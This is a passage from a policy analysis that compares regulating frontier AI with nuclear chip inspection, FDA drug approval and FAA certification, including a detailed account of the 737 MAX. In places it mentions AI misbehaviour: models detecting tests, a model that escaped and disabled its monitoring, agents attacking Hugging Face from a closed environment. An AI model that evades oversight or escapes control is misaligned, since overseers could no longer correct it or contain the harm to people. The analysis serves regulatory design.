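The agreement would apply the IAEA's method to chips. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, a set that cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared and monitored building. Governments would have 120 days to register these clusters, listing the chips' type, number and location and, where possible, their serial numbers. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because the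 Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced ones.

Scher and colleagues would also ban research on better AI chips and research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, because better algorithms would soon undermine a limit on compute.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Starting with the United States, it would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty",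 which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explained as forced dissolution.

The definition of superintelligence needs work. The sponsors' press release, republished in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines it as AI that *exceeds* human performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. A summary of the bill quoted by MeriTalk also includes AI that *matches* human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could argue that existing models already meet that description. Any trigger based on ability is also hard to apply before a system exists, though the pause would cover that gap while it lasted.

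The sponsors also want the United States to seek agreements with other countries. They would need one, since Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would take only about six months to catch up during an American pause.

### Inspecting the world's large chip clusters

No complete public count of the world's AI data centers exists, so any estimate of the inspectors needed has to start with a guess. Suppose there are 500 sites, each with the equivalent of about 10,000 H100s. Scher and colleagues want continuous monitoring, at first by inspectors with physical access to the chips. Keeping one inspector on duty day and night takes about five employees. If an American and a Chinese inspector are always present, each site needs about ten employees, and the 500 sites need about 5,000.

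That is about 17 times as many inspectors as the IAEA has, and it equals Scher and colleagues' rough estimate of the number of researchers at all the top AI companies combined. Most inspectors wouldn't need to be researchers, because a technician can count chips, check seals and read a power meter. But somebody has to judge whether the chips are training a new model or running an old one. Inspectors could make this easier by limiting the speed of the connections between chips, since training needs much faster connections than running a finished model. They could also rerun a sample of the owner's declared work and check whether the results match.

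The money is less of a problem. The NRC's whole budget, including offices and travel, comes to about $350,000 a year for each full-time post. At that rate, 5,000 inspectors would cost about $1.7 billion a year. At a site with over $300 million worth of chips, ten inspectors would cost $3.5 million a year, or roughly 1% of the price of the chips. With two inspectors during working hours, as at a nuclear plant, and cameras at night, the 500 sites would need only 1,000 people and $350 million a year.

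The smaller clusters would also need inspectors. If there were 20,000 such clusters and governments moved the chips into 1,000 monitored buildings, putting two daytime inspectors in each building would take 2,000 more people. Monitoring the chips where they are would be much harder, since 20,000 sites is nearly 30 times the number of nuclear facilities the IAEA monitors.

### Secrecy, evasion and state power

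Companies and armies would object to foreign inspectors, who could act as spies. A Chinese inspector in an American data center, for example, would see the code and data for a training run. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors look at data under supervision, with a record of what they open, and take no storage devices away. Sensitive sites, such as military ones, could rely more on automatic monitoring. These precautions are sensible, but inspectors could still remember useful ideas and pass them on. Lighter inspection of sensitive sites would also give governments the most privacy where a rival would most expect cheating.

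Evasion is a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find a data center with 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about one with 1,000 and expect agencies to struggle to find one with fewer than 100. By their figures for training speed, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would reach the legal limit of 10^24 operations in about 12 days.

They can reply that they set the limit low to leave a margin. The same cluster would need more than three years to reach 10^26, which gives an informer plenty of time. Under the agreement, whistleblowers and their families could get asylum abroad. Governments would also compare sales records with the register, just as a domestic agency would to find undeclared training. But the margin depends on the research ban, because a secret group with better algorithms wouldn't need 10^26, and a few people with ordinary computers are very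 hard to find.

Under the draft, a government that suspects cheating can request a surprise inspection, and the suspect country must open the site within 24 hours of approval. But every member of the executive council must approve, and the council would at first consist of the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of itself. Adopting the rule in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the draft otherwise follows on surprise inspections, would remove this weakness. Under that rule, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it.

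Governments would monitor where some AI researchers work, interview them, and punish them for publishing or teaching forbidden methods. These powers would worry people who have no interest in building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse them, but argue that the alternative is worse, because without an agreement perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. They also point out that the United States already restricts the publication of nuclear research. Their answer is reasonable if superintelligence is close and the ban would work, but someone who doubts either would see a lot of surveillance for very little benefit.

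As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb a data center, even in a country that had never signed. Members would promise not to retaliate against a justified attack, but a country outside the agreement would not be bound by that promise and might have nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues argue that the threat has to be explicit to deter anyone, and that attacks should stop once the danger is over. A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. Scher and colleagues admit they found no real precedent for this requirement.

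They also admit that governments don't yet want such an agreement, and suggest starting with smaller steps, such as a direct line between American and Chinese officials and advance notice of large training runs. Even those may be difficult for now. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI", according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*.

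## The medicines comparison: approval before sale

A reactor license covers one plant on one site, but once the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a medicine, the company can make millions of identical copies, which is closer to releasing an AI model. The FDA is also the agency Tutt and Gary Marcus had in mind when they proposed approving AI before sale.

### Two disasters and two laws

In 1937, the S.E. Massengill Company sold a liquid version of a strep throat drug, mostly for children. Its laboratory had checked the flavor, appearance and smell, but not whether the mixture was poisonous. The mixture contained diethylene glycol, a chemical used in antifreeze, and killed over 100 people. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024), which proposes an approval system for frontier AI, recounts how the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to retrieve the remaining 234 gallons.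 Selling an untested drug was legal at the time. The government could seize this one only because it contained no alcohol, which the word "elixir" on its label implied it did.

Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The FDA had 60 days to object, and if it did nothing, the company could start selling.

The next big change followed thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mainly in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept it off the American market by repeatedly asking for better evidence. But doctors had already given out samples, and the FDA later counted 17 affected births in the United States. In 1962, Congress required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. It gave the FDA 180 days to decide, and a company could no longer sell a drug just because the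 agency had not decided in time.

Thalidomide was an odd reason to require proof that drugs work, since the problem was safety and the FDA had used its existing power to stop it. But Congress was already considering a drug bill, and the disaster won it the votes to pass. An AI disaster could easily do the same for a pending AI bill, which is a good reason to fix the gaps in the current bills now.

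### A new drug's path to the pharmacy

1. The company tests the drug in the laboratory and on animals, then asks the FDA for permission to try it on people. The FDA has 30 days to object. If it doesn't, the trials can begin.
2. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to between 20 and 100 people, often healthy volunteers, to find a safe dose.
3. In phase 2, they give it to up to several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work.
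4. In phase 3, they usually test it on several hundred to 3,000 patients. They assign patients at random to the new drug or to a placebo or existing treatment, and compare the results.
5. The company applies for approval. The FDA takes up to 60 days to check that the application is complete. It then aims to decide within ten months, or six if the drug would be a major improvement.
6. The FDA approves the drug for particular uses, or explains what is wrong with the application.
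7. After approval, the company must report side effects. The FDA can require more studies, change the label or withdraw its approval.

Roughly one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. A company can start those trials if the FDA doesn't object, but it can't sell the drug until the FDA approves it. The FDA aims to finish its review for approval within ten months, and if the review runs late, the company has to keep waiting.

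The FDA has the most power over a drug just before it goes on sale. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) found that both the agency's powers and its success in using them drop significantly once a drug is on the market. Merck's painkiller Vioxx, for example, was on sale for five years and taken by about 20 million Americans before the company withdrew it in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks.

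### Staff, fees and deadlines

The FDA had almost 20,000 staff at the start of 2025, many of whom worked on food, medical devices or tobacco. That spring, the health department cut about 3,500 of its posts, which would have left around 16,000 people before later departures and rehiring. The department said it would spare drug reviewers and factory inspectors. But reviewers need lawyers, policy staff and computer systems, so cuts elsewhere can still delay decisions.

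For fiscal year 2027, a company pays $4,600,753 to submit an application that includes clinical data, according to FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. It also pays a program fee of $416,857 a year for an approved product. The application fee fell by 1.7% from the year before, but the estimated base revenue from these fees rose by almost 6%, to about $1.52 billion (RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*). By law, the FDA sets the fees so that 20% of the revenue comes from applications and 80% from program fees (Federal Register notice). Fees on products already on sale therefore fund most of the system, much as fees on existing reactors fund most of the NRC.

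User fees cover roughly two-thirds of the FDA's spending on drugs. The AI Now Institute thinks this gives the industry leverage over the agency. An AI developer could afford a similar fee, since $4.6 million would add about 2% to the cost of the hypothetical training run with 30,000 chips, which is about $220 million.

Congress introduced the fees in 1992, in return for deadlines for FDA reviews. GAO found that the median approval time for standard new drugs then fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. The FDA now meets its deadlines for about nine in ten applications.

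The deadlines may have affected safety, however. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed their data, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But it is plausible that reviewers who still have questions two days before a deadline sometimes approve the drug anyway. An AI regulator with a deadline would have the same problem.

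### What the 1962 law cost and what it prevented

The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known case against the 1962 law in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He found that companies introduced an average of about 40 new chemical compounds as drugs each year before the law and about 16 afterward. He used the size of the drug market to predict how many they would have introduced without the law. The prediction stayed near the old level, so he attributed the whole drop to the law.

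Peltzman also looked for evidence that the law had helped consumers by keeping useless drugs off the market. He reasoned that if it had, doctors would have been happier with the new drugs that were approved, and sales would have reflected this. He found little sign of it, and concluded that the law had hurt consumers about as much as a 5% to 10% tax on their drug purchases.

The 1962 law was a major cause of the decline in new drugs, but not the only one. The number had begun to fall before 1962, and it fell in other countries too. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, whose rules were looser, and found that research became much less productive in both countries, though more so in the United States. They thought regulation had roughly doubled the cost of a new drug there.

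Second, Peltzman counted a breakthrough and a slightly altered antihistamine as one drug each, so his count can't show how many of the lost drugs mattered. Third, his test of the benefits assumes that doctors can tell from experience whether a drug works. Often they can't, because many patients get better anyway. After 1962 the FDA used expert panels to review drugs it had cleared under the old law, and found that about 1,000 of some 3,400 products were ineffective, including many that doctors had been prescribing for years.

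Other researchers have tried to measure the harm from delay directly. In the early 1970s, the pharmacologist William Wardell showed that many useful drugs reached British patients years before they reached Americans. He estimated that one of them, the heart drug practolol, could save 10,000 American lives a year. Britain then restricted practolol in 1975 because it had damaged some patients' eyes, in some cases blinding them. Wardell was right that Americans were waiting too long for this type of drug, but his best example also shows that waiting can protect patients from harmful drugs.

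Philipson, Berndt and colleagues later measured the effect of the faster reviews after 1992. They estimated that earlier access to drugs had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most about 56,000. This suggests that the old reviews were too slow. It doesn't show that the FDA could drop the trials, because the faster reviewers still read the same kind of evidence.

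These estimates leave out harm to people other than the user, which matters more for AI than for medicines. Nearly all the harm from a bad medicine falls on the person who takes it, so patients and doctors have some reason to avoid it even without a regulator. If a model helps someone attack a hospital's computers, the victims never chose to use it, and the attacker still finds it worth buying. A study like Peltzman's, which measures what a product is worth to its buyers, would count that sale as a benefit.

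### Three studies of an "FDA for AI"

Salvador gives several reasons why approval regulation suits frontier AI. Developers build their models in roughly the same stages, so a regulator can put its checks between stages. There are few frontier models, so a small agency could examine each one closely. Developers know far more about their models than anyone else, and having to win approval gives them a reason to share what they know. Approval also makes the most sense where a single failure could be disastrous.

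He also went through the obstacles and graded 12 of them. Five were "deep", meaning that approval would fail without a lot more work:

- a developer might deploy a model without permission, for example inside the company, or swap the approved model for another;
- nobody has a complete list of what a safe model must and must not do;
- nobody has reliable experiments to show that a model meets each requirement;
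- a fixed compute threshold becomes less useful as training gets more efficient;
- the reviews might slow American companies enough to cost them their lead.

The second and third are the most serious, because without them the regulator would have nothing to approve. The first three phases of a drug's trials are designed to answer questions that everyone has already agreed on.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) draws on interviews with 20 experts to compare general-purpose models with the medical devices that the FDA considers riskiest, such as heart valves. It finds the models at least as complex and potentially as dangerous. But regulators understand how medicines cause harm, and that harm begins when a company distributes the product. A danger from AI might start in the training data, the training itself or what a customer builds, and it isn't always clear which.

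The institute still wanted approval before a model goes on general release, with a second approval for some high-risk uses. Until there are good tests, the regulator would set lighter requirements and insist on more disclosure, then tighten the rules as it learned. The FDA developed in roughly this way, though it took 24 years and a second disaster before drug makers had to prove effectiveness as well as safety.

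The AI Now Institute was more doubtful about approving the models themselves. It thought the FDA's methods worked best on a finished application, such as a program that reads X-rays, because a regulator can ask whether it serves its purpose. For a general-purpose model, it called identifying every possible harm in advance "potentially intractable", and suggested looking to financial regulation instead.

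The institute is right that the evidence is better for applications, but an agency that looked only at applications would miss some of the worst dangers. A criminal can ask Birch's model directly for help with a cyberattack, and a model that escapes from its developer can do harm without being part of an application. A regulator has to examine the model itself to assess these dangers.

AI Now's other main argument was that approval makes companies produce knowledge about their products. Before the FDA demanded trials, even the companies selling most drugs knew little about how they worked. AI Now also wanted developers to prove their models' benefits, as drug companies do. That would be hard for a model with many uses. It also matters less for a frontier model than for a product such as a hiring program, whose buyers may be paying for something that doesn't work.

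### Whether any AI test resembles a clinical trial

A clinical trial works because the company and the FDA agree beforehand what to measure, such as how many patients are alive after two years. Because chance decides who gets the drug, a difference between the patients who got it and those who didn't probably comes from the drug.

Some AI tests are close to a phase 3 drug trial, such as the comparison that S.5616 would require between people with and without a model. A researcher could recruit 200 students with no laboratory training, give half of them the model, and see how many in each group complete a harmless version of a dangerous procedure. Such a test is slow and expensive, and the result applies only to people like those students. The model might help an experienced chemist much more, or not at all.

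Developers more often use benchmarks or have testers attack the model. A benchmark resembles what drug researchers call a surrogate endpoint, a quick measurement that stands in for the outcome they care about. Tumor shrinkage is one example. Surrogates can be badly misleading. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, which seemed likely to save lives. When researchers ran a proper trial, patients on two of the drugs died more than twice as often as those on a placebo. Similarly, a model may refuse every dangerous question on a benchmark and still be unsafe.

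Sample size is another problem. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a certain side effect, the true rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. Statisticians get this limit by dividing three by the number of patients. A developer can run a million test questions overnight, and if nothing goes wrong, the failure rate on similar questions is probably below 3 in a million. But at that rate, a service that answers a billion questions a day could still fail 3,000 times a day. Attackers also look for questions that cause failures instead of choosing them at random.

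No test yet does for loss of control what a clinical trial does for a medicine. Nobody knows what to measure, and a model may detect that it is being tested. A later study by the Ada Lovelace Institute found that evaluations are useful but can't establish on their own that a product is safe, according to ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*.

The Ada Lovelace Institute suggested releasing a model to a small group first, such as vetted researchers, and watching what happens. This is probably the nearest equivalent to phases 1 and 2 of clinical trials, and Anthropic did something like it when it gave Mythos to selected organizations. It reveals ordinary faults and some kinds of misuse. But the people who would misuse a model most seriously won't be in the group, so the developer learns little about them until the general release.

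### Approving a model that keeps changing

A pill that the FDA approved in 2010 has the same active ingredient today. The manufacturer needs approval before it makes a major change to how it produces the drug. It usually gives 30 days' notice of a moderate change, and it can include a minor one in its next yearly report.

An AI regulator could use the same three levels, though sorting changes into them would be as hard as it would be under a rule like the NRC's. Under Salvador's plan, a developer that altered its model during the review would have to repeat a large sample of the tests. After approval, it would notify the regulator before fine-tuning the model for safety, and could normally keep selling it while officials repeated some of the tests. This is sensible, because a developer that discovers how its model can be misused should fix it that day, but people would be using a version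 nobody had finished checking.

The FDA already lets makers of AI-based medical devices get a plan for future changes approved along with the device. The company says what it will change, how it will test the result and what would count as a failure. The Ada Lovelace Institute similarly wanted developers to document the changes they expect to make. Such a plan could cover new safeguards or new training data, but it could hardly cover a new ability the developer didn't expect.

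Small changes also add up. The FDA can clear some devices because they resemble one already on the market. The institute noted that after several generations, a device can be very different from the original. If Birch released a slightly better model every month, and the regulator compared each one only with the last, it might never do a full review. The regulator should compare each version with the last one it fully tested.

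The regulator would also need to know that the model on sale was the one it had approved. Salvador cites Volkswagen as a warning. The company fitted 11 million cars with software that reduced emissions only during laboratory tests, and it misled regulators until an employee told them the truth in August 2015. A model runs on the developer's own computers, so swapping it would be much easier than altering a car. Inspectors could compare the weights in use with a digital fingerprint of the approved version if they could get into the data center.

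### Ten months against seven weeks

Frontier models overtake one another quickly. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports a 2026 finding by Epoch AI that the leading model on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, held first place for a median of about seven weeks. The lead had changed hands 17 times since February 2024. A standard ten-month drug review lasts about 43 weeks, long enough for six such leads.

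The best models would also improve considerably. Epoch AI estimates that the top score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, it would rise almost 12 points in ten months, more than the gap between OpenAI's o1-mini of September 2024 and its o3 of April 2025.

Drug companies can tolerate the wait for approval because a patent lasts 20 years from filing, and Congress lets them recover some of the time they lose to trials and reviews. An AI developer whose model leads its competitors for seven weeks has no such protection.

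However, the seven weeks measures how long a model stays ahead of its competitors, not how long it stays useful or dangerous. If every developer had to wait ten months, models would come out in the same order, and each could still lead for seven weeks. The bigger problem is that foreign developers might not wait. The companies' own researchers would not wait either, and could keep using models 12 points better than any available to the public or to the people defending hospitals and banks.

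The number of reviews would be manageable. If a new model takes the lead every seven weeks, that makes seven or eight a year, compared with the 50 new drugs that the FDA's drug center approved in 2024. A regulator would have to review other frontier models too, but it could assign many people to each one.

A review could also start before the model is finished. In 2020, the FDA authorized Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine for emergency use three weeks after the company asked, partly because FDA staff had followed the trials from the start. Since 2025, the agency has aimed to review a few selected drugs in one or two months. A review of four to eight weeks therefore seems possible for AI, if the tests are ready beforehand and reviewers can see the model during training. Learning what to test for takes years, and skipping that work would not speed up a review much.

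### Permission before internal use

The FDA's rules for new drugs apply when a company sells a drug and when it first gives one to a person. The second trigger is the better precedent for AI that never leaves the company. If approval depended only on sale, Cedar, which keeps its model for its own research, would never have to apply.

The AI Now Institute pointed out that the AI market is hard to define. If it includes every company that develops AI for its own use, Walmart is an AI company. A compute threshold would solve most of that problem, since Walmart is unlikely to train a frontier model to manage its warehouses.

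Under a rule like the FDA's, Cedar would submit a plan before its staff began using the model. The plan would specify which computers the model could reach, what it could do without human approval, who would monitor it, and what would make Cedar switch it off. The regulator would have 30 days to object. If it didn't, Cedar could start on a closed network with a few researchers, then give the model more users and more freedom as the results came in. Drug trials expand in the same way, and the FDA can halt one at any point if patients are in danger.

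This would delay a developer by one month instead of ten, and it would apply before an escape like Birch's. But Cedar's researchers can hardly plan the first stage without running the model, so the rule would have to allow some testing in isolation, just as the FDA lets companies test a compound on animals. Someone would have to define how much isolation is enough, since OpenAI's agents were supposed to be in a closed environment when they attacked Hugging Face.

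Approval would be harder to enforce for AI models than for drugs. A company testing a drug in secret needs doctors and patients, and it can't use the results to get approval. An AI developer only has to run the model on its own machines, and it benefits at once from the model's work. For this reason, Salvador ranked unauthorized internal use among the deepest problems and wanted better protection for whistleblowers. On-site inspectors would also help.

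The people at risk are also different. Volunteers in a drug trial hear about the dangers and sign a consent form, but if Cedar's model gets out and attacks a power company, the customers who lose electricity will not have agreed to the risk.

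## The aviation comparison: certification delegated to manufacturers

The NRC and the FDA use their own staff to judge an application. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, leaves most of that work to people paid by the manufacturer. The FRONTIER Act's private auditors would be more independent than these people, but the FAA's experience is still the best evidence of what happens when a regulator relies on checks done by others.

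### How an aircraft gets its certificates

The first six steps below condense the seven phases in the FAA's *How it Works* (2026). The last step continues as long as the aircraft flies.

1. The manufacturer describes the aircraft and applies. The FAA appoints a project manager and works out how many staff it needs.
2. The two sides settle the certification basis, which is the set of rules this design must meet. If the aircraft has a feature that the existing rules didn't foresee, the FAA writes special conditions for it.
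3. The manufacturer writes certification plans. For each rule, it proposes to show compliance by a test, an analysis, an inspection or a simulation, and the FAA decides whether that would be good enough.
4. The manufacturer builds and tests prototypes. FAA inspectors check that they match the design, and the FAA then authorizes and oversees the official flight tests.
5. The FAA issues a type certificate, which approves the design.
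6. The FAA audits the factory and issues a production certificate, which lets the company make copies. Each copy needs an airworthiness certificate, but according to the FAA's *Production Certificates*, the company can get one "without further showing".
7. The manufacturer must report dangerous failures. The FAA can order owners to make repairs, or ground every aircraft of that type.

A new airliner usually takes five to nine years to certify. That is far too slow for AI, but an AI regulator could copy the second and third steps. Special conditions let an agency deal with something new without rewriting its whole rulebook. If the developer Birch had to agree on its tests before it finished training a model, it couldn't switch to easier ones after seeing the results.

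A manufacturer can also certify a new model by amending an old type certificate, and the parts of the aircraft it doesn't change can often stay under older rules. The 737 MAX was the 12th derivative of the 737, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). The FAA had certified the original in 1967.

### A large agency with few certifiers

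The FAA's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027* lists 44,846 full-time-equivalent staff for fiscal year 2026. Of these, 28,470 run air traffic control and only 7,482 work in safety oversight and certification, so using the whole agency as a benchmark for an AI regulator overstates the safety staff by a factor of six.

Even the smaller figure includes people who inspect airlines, check pilots' health and investigate accidents. At the end of fiscal year 2025, the FAA had 57 non-supervisory inspectors for the manufacture of large transport aircraft and 194 for other manufacturing, compared with almost 2,600 for airlines and general aviation, according to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Oversight and Certification Workforce Plan*. A separate group of engineers reviews designs. The service that employs the certification staff received $379.2 million for 2026 (AIA's *FY27 THUD Appropriations Letter*),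 which is less than 3% of the FAA's operations budget.

The FAA is struggling to keep its inspectors and engineers. In fiscal year 2025 it hired 338 inspectors and lost 424, and it hired 60 engineers and lost 91, according to AVweb's *FAA Calls For More Safety Inspectors, Engineers*. The Transportation Department's deputy inspector general told Congress in March that FAA inspectors sometimes use video to check things they would usually need to see in person (Bloomberg Government's *FAA Inspector Shortage Threatens Air Safety, Watchdog Warns* (2026)).

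Manufacturers pay very little of the cost of running the FAA. About 96% of the operations money that the FAA has requested for 2027 would come from a trust fund financed by taxes on tickets, freight and fuel. So the FAA's problems with Boeing didn't come from depending on the company's fees to pay salaries.

### Why the FAA delegates

A new airliner requires thousands of findings, which are signed decisions that some part of the design meets a rule. The FAA can authorize private individuals to make findings for it, and it had 8,452 of these designees at the end of 2025, including doctors who examine pilots. For large companies, it uses Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). The company sets up a unit of its own employees, and a finding signed by a member of the unit counts as the FAA's. The FAA had 63 of these authorizations for aircraft certification, and Boeing has had one since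 2009.

The FAA has good reasons to delegate. Boeing's engineers know the aircraft better than any official could, and the FAA would need a much larger staff to check everything itself. Delegation also lets government engineers skip routine items, such as a seat that closely resembles earlier ones, and concentrate on what is new or dangerous.

GAO estimated in 2004 that delegates performed more than 90% of the FAA's certification activities, and an FAA official told The New York Times in 2019 that Boeing had been certifying 96% of its own work. These figures count a seat and a flight-control computer as one item each, so they don't show how much of the risk the FAA had delegated.

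The FAA was moving toward more delegation. A 2017 guide from the FAA and the industry described a transition to "progressively less direct involvement of the FAA" in a company's compliance work. On October 5, 2018, 24 days before the first crash of a 737 MAX, President Trump signed a law that pushed the agency to delegate still more.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing launched the MAX in 2011 to compete with a more efficient Airbus. The new engines were larger and sat farther forward, and in some maneuvers they could push the nose up. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose back down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

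At first, MCAS worked only at high speed. It needed signals from two kinds of sensor and could move the stabilizer by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, and let it act on a single sensor that measured the angle of the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down again each time the pilots pulled it up.

The FAA at first delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of 91. It also let Boeing's unit approve the safety assessment that covered MCAS.

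Boeing had a strong commercial reason to play MCAS down. If the FAA had required pilots to train for the MAX in a simulator, Boeing would have owed Southwest Airlines $1 million for each aircraft it had ordered. Investigators later found that important information had not reached the people at the FAA who needed it:

- Boeing assumed that pilots would react to an unwanted MCAS activation within four seconds. In 2012, one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. Boeing didn't tell the FAA.
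- In 2013, Boeing staff proposed presenting MCAS to outsiders as part of an older system, because a new name might mean more certification work and training. A Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed.
- Some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the more powerful MCAS of 2016. Key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training didn't. The latter agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.
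- An alert that should have warned pilots when the two angle sensors disagreed didn't work on most MAX aircraft. Boeing learned this in August 2017, soon after deliveries began, and told neither the FAA nor the airlines for over a year.

The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. In October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed 13 minutes after takeoff and killed all 189 people on board, as JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) recounts. A faulty sensor had set off MCAS. The FAA told pilots how to respond, and its analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after takeoff and killed 157 more, bringing the total to 346. The FAA grounded the MAX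 three days later, after most other countries had done so, and did not lift the order for 20 months.

### What the investigators concluded

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, is the most detailed account. The staff blamed engineering failures, deception by the company and significant errors in government oversight, according to Levin (2020), in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*. They also found that people inside Boeing had raised concerns about MCAS and that the company had dismissed or mishandled those concerns, as AirInsight (2020) reported.

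One of the staff's five main themes was "conflicted representation", meaning that Boeing employees who were supposed to act for the FAA did not. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. The FAA office that supervised Boeing's unit of about 1,500 people had a little over 40 employees.

Two other reviews disagreed about how much to blame the certification process. A panel of regulators from the United States and nine other jurisdictions found in 2019 that the FAA had never examined MCAS as a complete system, because the information was scattered across many documents. A committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary concluded in January 2020 that the FAA had followed its procedures and that delegation was sound in general.

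Both could be right. More FAA reviewers reading the same documents might still have missed the danger, because the documents left out the worst facts. But delegation made it easier to leave them out, because the people who first learned of problems worked for Boeing, and their managers were responsible for delivering the aircraft.

### The 2020 law and the door plug

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Under this law:

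- Boeing still nominates the members of its unit, but the FAA must approve each one and give them an FAA adviser to talk to.
- Managers may not interfere with a member's work for the FAA.
- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including about systems that can change an aircraft's path without a command from the pilot.
- The FAA must check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates findings on critical systems.

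The FAA put the provisions on oversight and interference into its standing ODA procedures only in fiscal year 2025, according to its workforce plan.

On January 5, 2024, a panel that filled an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 at about 16,000 feet. All 177 people on board survived. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel's four bolts to repair some rivets and never put the bolts back. They also kept no record of removing the panel. The accident resulted from poor factory work, which the production certificate is supposed to prevent. The certified design was fine, so the rules for approving designs had little to do with the accident. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated and blamed Boeing's training and oversight of its workers. It also found the FAA's inspections ineffective.

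The FAA capped production of the MAX and sent more inspectors to the factories. In its 2027 budget request, it asks for 24 new certification posts and promises a larger presence at Boeing and its fuselage maker, Spirit. But the workforce plan forecasts 53 inspectors for large transport manufacturing in 2027, four fewer than in 2025, so the larger presence seems to depend on moving inspectors from other work.

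Pressure on Boeing's unit has also continued. In September 2025 the FAA proposed a $3.1 million fine, partly because a Boeing employee had pushed a unit member to sign off on a 737 MAX that the member thought did not meet the rules. Later that month, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some of its own airworthiness certificates for the MAX, a power the agency had taken away in 2019.

### Safety-critical software

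MCAS was software, and aviation has a strict software standard called DO-178C. Engineers first assess how bad a failure could be. The FAA wants the probability of a catastrophic failure to be less than about one in a billion per flight hour. Nobody can test a program for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, so the standard requires more careful work the worse a failure could be.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | Objectives needing an independent check | Testing of the code |
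|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually the loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | Every condition affects the result |
| B | Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | 18 | Every decision goes both ways |
| C | Major, with possible injuries or a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | 5 | Every statement runs |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No coverage required |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | No coverage required |

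Suppose a program sounds a warning if the aircraft is low and its wheels are up. At level C, the tests must run every statement, including the one that sounds the warning. At level B, they must also include a case where the warning does not sound. At level A, they must also show that changing only the height changes the result, and that changing only the wheels does too.

Engineers also trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the test that checks it. They must remove or justify any code they can't trace to a requirement.

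None of this catches a bad requirement. MCAS seems to have worked as specified. Boeing had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as only "major", partly because it expected pilots to react quickly. If it had rated the failure as catastrophic, the rules would not have let MCAS depend on one sensor. A system that matches effort to danger therefore needs someone independent to check the danger rating.

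An AI regulator could use a similar scale. A model that sorts research papers on a closed network needs less scrutiny than one that can run programs across a data center. But requirements can't easily be traced to code in a trained model. A developer can write down that the model must never help make a pathogen, but no line of code or group of weights is known to carry out that requirement. Testing every line of code also proves little, because answering a single question can run nearly all the code that multiplies the weights, whether or not the answer is safe.

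A regulator could, however, demand something like level A evidence for the ordinary software around the model (the access controls, the monitoring and the off switch), because engineers wrote it line by line. Such evidence would have been useful in the case of Birch's escaped model, which disabled some of its monitoring.

### Who chooses, pays and dismisses the checker

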